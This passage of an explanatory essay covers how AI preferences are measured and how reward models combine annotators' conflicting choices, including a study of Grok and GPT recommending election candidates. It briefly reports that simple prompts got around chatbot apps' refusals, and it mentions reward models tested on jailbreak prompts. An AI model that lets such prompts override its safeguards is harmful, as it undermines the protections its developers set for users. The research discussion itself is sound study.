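These percentages are hard to compare between models because a model can pass the test with win rates that never change. A model that always answered "A" would produce a 50 per cent win rate at every step and score 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its win rates also changed unusually little from step to step. The base version of GLM-4.5, trained only to predict text, had the lowest, 10.1 per cent. The researchers calculated its choices from token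 probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. Its results still followed a steady trend about as closely as any other model's.

The experiment is more convincing about what held-out predictions can prove. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple predictor to 80 per cent of the pairs and used it to predict the model's choices in the rest from the step number and the fixed outcome. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and another in which it didn't, the prediction was higher for the first 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 66 per cent when the step numbers were shuffled. A score can therefore predict unseen choices well even if the model often reverses itself when an outcome improves slightly. The main evidence in *Utility Engineering* is good held-out prediction, which shows only a general tendency.

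Failures were also more common on some subjects. With reasoning, 89 per cent of comparisons about life and species passed, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would fit the idea of several orderings.

### A forced vote

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* quotes the prompt, which ended "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Through the API, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97 per cent. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than a tenth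 of the races.

The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok at first declined to answer the same question. OpenAI said the study therefore didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the research, replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones.

The percentages show how consistently each model leaned towards one party, but give little indication of how strongly. Most of the races offer much the same choice between two parties, so a model that slightly favours one party and always gives its most likely answer will choose that party in almost every race. Grok was also more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal, so other considerations could outweigh its lean.

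A smaller test suggests that the two leans have different sources. Parikh repeated 30 races without web search. GPT-6.1 Sol chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose three Democrats. Grok's Republican lean seems to depend on what it searched for and found, while GPT's Democratic lean appears even without search. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was already in its weights.

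The researchers could not test the model alone, at least for Grok. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If these tokens contained instructions, they may have affected Grok's searches, refusals or choice of candidate. A forced choice given to a commercial system measures the whole system, including its search tools and any hidden text.

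### Telling the explanations apart

The forced choices are too regular to be random. Scores predict new choices and change little when researchers translate or rephrase the question. However, most of these predictions are about more questions of the same kind, so they can't show whether the model has a stable disposition that would also appear in other formats or only a stable way of responding to forced choices.

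A better test would fit scores to a model's forced choices and use them to predict its answers in a different format, such as one with a neutral option. If the scores measure a stable disposition, the model should choose the neutral option mostly when two outcomes have close scores, and it should still choose between outcomes whose scores are far apart. If the forced-choice format creates the preference, even large gaps should disappear or reverse in the new format. Researchers would have to keep the neutral answers in the analysis, because the test depends on which pairs receive them.

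This test wouldn't be enough for measuring how a model values lives, because the model may have learned to call all lives equal. Researchers could instead ask it to make a practical decision, such as ranking applications for medical aid, and change only the applicants' nationality. If GPT-4o's rankings followed the exchange rates, its forced choices would have revealed a preference that didn't show in its neutral answers. If nationality made no difference, there would be little reason to think the exchange rates reflect values that guide its decisions.

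To test whether a model has several dispositions, researchers could ask it many related questions in one conversation and repeat this in many new conversations. If it always favoured children in half of the conversations and always favoured people of high status in the other half, that would be good evidence for two preference orderings. If its answers varied as much within conversations as between them, a mixture of orderings might still describe the totals, but there would be no sign of separate dispositions that last beyond a single answer. The researchers would have to control for the model keeping its later answers consistent with its first, for example by asking the questions in different orders.

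Because the model can carry out the task it picks, an experimenter could also test how strong its preference is by making the favoured task longer or harder and seeing when the model switches. A preference that disappears when the other task is slightly shorter is much weaker than one that survives a large difference, even if both are perfectly consistent when the tasks are equally long.

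## Combining the choices of people who disagree

Chawla and colleagues attributed a language model's contradictory choices to several preference orderings within one system. Annotators normally have different orderings because they want different things, but a developer who trains one reward model on everybody's choices fits a single set of scores and treats all disagreement as noise. This does little harm if the conflicting choices are mistakes. If the annotators' preferences differ, the scores depend on how training combines their choices, and the developer may never have decided how to combine them.

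### Mistakes and real differences

In 2022, InstructGPT contractors who produced training data agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, and a second group who produced none agreed on 77.3 per cent. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, annotators could also call a tie, and their agreement was close to 80 per cent on 300 samples. The rate depends heavily on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56 per cent of the time.

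These figures don't show why people disagreed. Any of them could arise because annotators have the same tastes but make mistakes, or because they have different tastes and make no mistakes. A researcher can tell these cases apart by asking the same person the same question again, since people will usually not repeat a mistake but should repeat a choice that reflects a real preference.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the patients and their details to make the questions harder to recognise. People gave their own usual answer about 99 per cent of the time on questions where nearly everyone chose the same patient, and 86 to 90 per cent of the time on controversial ones.

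Choices on one controversial question were almost evenly split, with 52.9 per cent going to patient A. If everyone had tossed a coin each time, each person's more common answer would have made up about 60 per cent of their answers. The actual figure was 86.4 per cent, so two answers from the same person agreed roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for answers from two random people. Most of the split therefore came from real disagreement between people, though the sample was only 52 people.

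Many of the changed answers look like close calls. On that question, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers more often when their overall choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. Someone who is indifferent between two patients isn't making a mistake by choosing differently on different days, though the choice still matters to the patients.

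Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's choices from each session. Models of the same person's sessions agreed on 80 per cent of possible questions, and models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. This comparison probably understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others, because each session model learned from about 60 choices, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions. Even for an invented participant who always followed the same rule, the session models agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

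Judgements of chatbot responses may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One of the responses drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so preferences might have looked more stable if participants had been required to pick one response.

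If each answer had the same chance of being a slip, a self-agreement rate of 68 per cent would imply slips on 20 per cent of answers. Two people with the same taste would then also agree only 68 per cent of the time. A developer needs this baseline to interpret the rate of agreement between annotators, and can get it by repeating a small share of the questions. Repetition misses some mistakes, though. An annotator who always overlooks the same factual error will seem to have a stable preference, and one who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it just to be consistent.

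### A majority against an average

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about cleaning carpets. Answer A is two lines long, and answer B adds a warning about cleaners that damage wool. Sixty people have synthetic carpets, find the warning tedious and prefer A by 1 unit. Forty have wool carpets and prefer B by 5 units. On average, B is better by (40 × 5 − 60 × 1)/100, or 1.4 units.

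If nobody makes a mistake, A gets 60 per cent of the votes, because a vote from someone who cares a lot counts the same as a vote from someone who hardly cares. Now suppose that each person chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. A person who prefers A by 1 unit picks it 73 per cent of the time, and a person who prefers B by 5 units picks A only 0.7 per cent of the time. A's share of the votes is then

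0.6 × σ(1) + 0.4 × σ(−5) = 0.44

and B wins. The mistakes carry information about strength, because people make more of them when they care less. The majority loses about a quarter of its votes to mistakes, while the minority loses almost none.

| Noise | Synthetic owners who pick A | Wool owners who pick A | A's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Half the Bradley–Terry noise above | 88% | 0.005% | 53% |
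| The Bradley–Terry noise above | 73% | 0.7% | 44% |
| Twice that noise | 62% | 8% | 40% |
| Ten times that noise | 52% | 38% | 47% |

The winner therefore depends on how noisy the choices are, and this can't be inferred from the votes. A share of 44 per cent could come from these carpet owners. It could also come from people who never make mistakes, 56 per cent of whom prefer B, or from a group in which everyone prefers B by 0.24 units.

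### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how reward-model training combines conflicting choices. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input. The annotator's identity and the instructions they received are hidden context, and so is the carpet's material if the prompt doesn't mention it.

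Bradley–Terry training provably ranks options by their Borda count when the data include every pair equally often. An option's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the other options. The name comes from an election method in which a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

This is because the best fit makes each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it has more expected wins and therefore more actual wins.

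With three or more options, the Borda winner can lose a direct vote against another option. Suppose nobody makes mistakes and there is a third carpet answer, C. The 60 synthetic owners rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 wool owners rank them B, C, A. A gets 60 per cent of the vote against each rival, so its Borda count is 60 per cent. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so its count is 70 per cent and it comes first, even though most people prefer A to B.

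If the developer replaces C with a different answer, the result can flip. Suppose the synthetic owners now rank the answers A, C, B and the wool owners rank them B, A, C. A's count rises to 80 per cent and B's falls to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Borda count partly reflects strength of preference, because people with a strong preference between two options tend to rank others between them, but this only works if the developer happens to include suitable options.

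The Borda count also gives people a reason to answer dishonestly. When B was ahead with 70 per cent, the synthetic owners could have pretended to prefer C to B. B's count would have fallen to 40 per cent and C's would have risen from 20 to 50, so A would have won with 60. One annotator among many has little influence, but a coordinated group could change the result this way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but badly harms those who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could be dangerous,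 because a small group could outweigh everyone else.

Scores from pooled choices usually rank the options by their average value if people's values vary independently and in the same way for every option. The carpet answers don't meet this condition, because people disagree much more about the wool warning than about the short answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can recover the order of the averages in every case from pooled, error-free comparisons, however many there are.

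### How much value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far the result can fall short of the best average. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise:

P(user picks x over y) = σ(β × (u(x) − u(y)))

Here u is the user's value for a response, and a larger β means less noise. A method's distortion is the best possible average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the group of users on which it does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means users may get only a third of the average value they could have had.

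If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. For ordinary Bradley–Terry scores without a drift penalty, the worst case is higher than this figure but no higher than its square.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry scores |
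|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

To see where the loss comes from, suppose β is 5. About 9 per cent of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 91 per cent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.04. A's average value is 0.09, about 2.5 times that of any other response. The 9 per cent almost always pick A, and the 91 per cent pick it 45 per cent of the time because they hardly care which response they get, so A receives half the votes against each other response. Votes between any two of the other responses also split evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest.

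The drift penalty in RLHF can make the loss much larger, with distortion that grows exponentially with β. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most people love response C, but the starting model almost never writes it and the penalty keeps it rare. That leaves A, which the majority mildly likes, and B, which a tiny minority loves. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, so the scores for A and B mostly reflect how often each beats C. B beats C slightly more often because of the minority, so training makes the model write B almost every time.

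This example depends on comparisons of responses that the starting model rarely writes. It is an open question whether the loss can be as large when the developer samples the responses from the starting model. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

These results describe worst cases and don't estimate the loss among real annotators. The ratio also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons can't reveal. In the example with 9 per cent of users, adding 1 to every value would leave all the votes unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.05.

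### Asking each person more than once

The limit for all methods applies when each user makes one comparison. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) examines how many times each user must compare the same two options on the same task to recover the order of the averages.

Repeats help because they show how much each person wavers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers A by 1 unit picks B about one time in four, while someone who prefers it by 5 units almost never does. The analyst can turn each person's answers into an estimated gap and then average the gaps instead of the votes. One of the methods uses harmonic numbers, H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H_0 = 0. If a person picks A in W out of d repeats, the estimated gap is

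(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β

Suppose the carpet owners choose with half the original noise, so that β is 2 and A gets 53 per cent of the votes. With eight repeats, a wool owner who always picks B has an estimated gap of −1.36, while a synthetic owner who picks A seven times out of eight has an estimated gap of 0.80. On average, the method still puts A ahead with seven repeats but puts B ahead with eight. Even then, B's lead is so small that confirming it would take millions of people, so a real study would need more repeats.

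Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats must grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference between two options' average values. Halving Δ therefore adds a roughly fixed number of repeats. A simpler method, which keeps each estimated gap within the allowed range before averaging, would need about four times as many repeats when Δ is halved.

They also propose a method that needs fewer comparisons. It stops after a random number of repeats for each user and gives later repeats extra weight, because few users reach them. In simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task on average, even as Δ fell from 0.06 to 0.002, though some users still had to answer many times.

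The theory assumes that repeated answers are independent and that everyone's answers have the same known level of noise. But people remember their earlier answers, and some read more carefully than others. A careful person with a mild preference can answer as consistently as a careless person with a strong one, and the method would then give the careful person too much weight.

### Rankings of models

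Chatbot Arena pools its users' votes with a single Bradley–Terry model, so its rankings have the same weakness. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could give users less value on average than a lower-ranked one. The rankings can also depend on which models are compared with each other, and Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. The data contain little information for telling users apart. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average.

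In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of the 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes in a 2023 dataset of 13,383 users. They then compared these rankings with the pooled one. The average Spearman correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. They conclude that the pooled ranking is misleading for most users.

This doesn't follow from the numbers, because individual rankings based on so few votes are very noisy. Users made an average of 59 comparisons each among 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's comparisons. With six comparisons, luck alone typically moves a model's win rate by about 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, individual rankings would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the pooled ranking, even if all users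 had identical preferences.

The large difference between the two methods is also suspicious, because both used the same votes. If users' preferences were unrelated to the pooled ranking, the Elo ratings should have shown a correlation near zero too. With so few votes, some models win or lose every comparison, which makes their best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores infinite. Elo ratings stay finite because each vote changes them by a limited amount.

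Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero. A better test would be to simulate random votes from the pooled ranking, with as many votes per user as in the real data, and check whether the real correlations are lower than the simulated ones. Gârbacea and colleagues also found that users' topics and writing style helped predict their individual ratings, which suggests that some of the differences are real, but they tested this on only 18 users.

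### The alternatives and the data they need

The cheapest alternative uses the comparisons the developer already has. In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic data in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. They trained the reward model without labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. Developers can treat a drop like this as a sign of hidden context.

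The predicted range can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful response, and measured how often each one scored the harmful response above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25 per cent of the time. Another version of the distributional method did so 32 per cent of the time when they used its average score, but only 13 per cent when they used the bottom of its range. This version judged helpfulness almost as accurately as the ordinary model, at 66 per cent compared with 68.

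This approach needs no extra labels, but because the data is anonymous, a wide range could mean either that people disagree or that each person wavers. The range also doesn't show who would dislike the response.

Separate reward models for different groups would solve the carpet problem if the assistant could find out what the carpet is made of. Synthetic owners would get A and wool owners would get B, so nobody would have to weigh one group against the other. But the developer would need to know each annotator's group and collect enough comparisons from every group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) adds to the theory for groups.

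If the groups aren't known, a developer can try to model how opinion divides on each pair, which requires several people to judge the same responses. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used only datasets with at least two judges for every response, and in some cases the judges were reward models instead of people. One of the original datasets had a single annotator for most comparisons. Training a reward model for each individual requires even more data per person, and in Ryan and colleagues' tests, such models did worse than a non-personalized model trained on many people's choices.

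A developer who has to give everyone the same model can still choose the voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model whose responses win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other model that stays as close to the starting model. If the model doesn't have to stay close to the starting model and one response beats every other in a direct vote, the model always gives that response. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it gives each of the three some of the time.

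Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a drift penalty and whichever pairs the annotators compare. It uses the vote shares of individual pairs, which requires more information than a set of scores. Its guarantee weakens as choices become less noisy. If the carpet owners never made mistakes, the method would give everyone answer A, because A wins 60 per cent of the vote.

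Giving everyone B produces the higher average value, while giving everyone A follows the majority. More data wouldn't settle which matters more, so someone has to decide. Aiyer and Shao explicitly leave open whether the average is the right target.

For public rankings, they describe two ways to avoid relying on one average. One is to produce separate leaderboards for different prompts, so a programmer and a novelist can use different lists. This divides the votes among more rankings, so each is less certain unless it also uses information from similar prompts. The other is to use voting theory to build a leaderboard that stays stable when users have different preferences. They also mention a method for estimating the average, which assumes that people's values vary symmetrically. The carpet owners would violate this assumption, because the minority cares five times as much as the majority.
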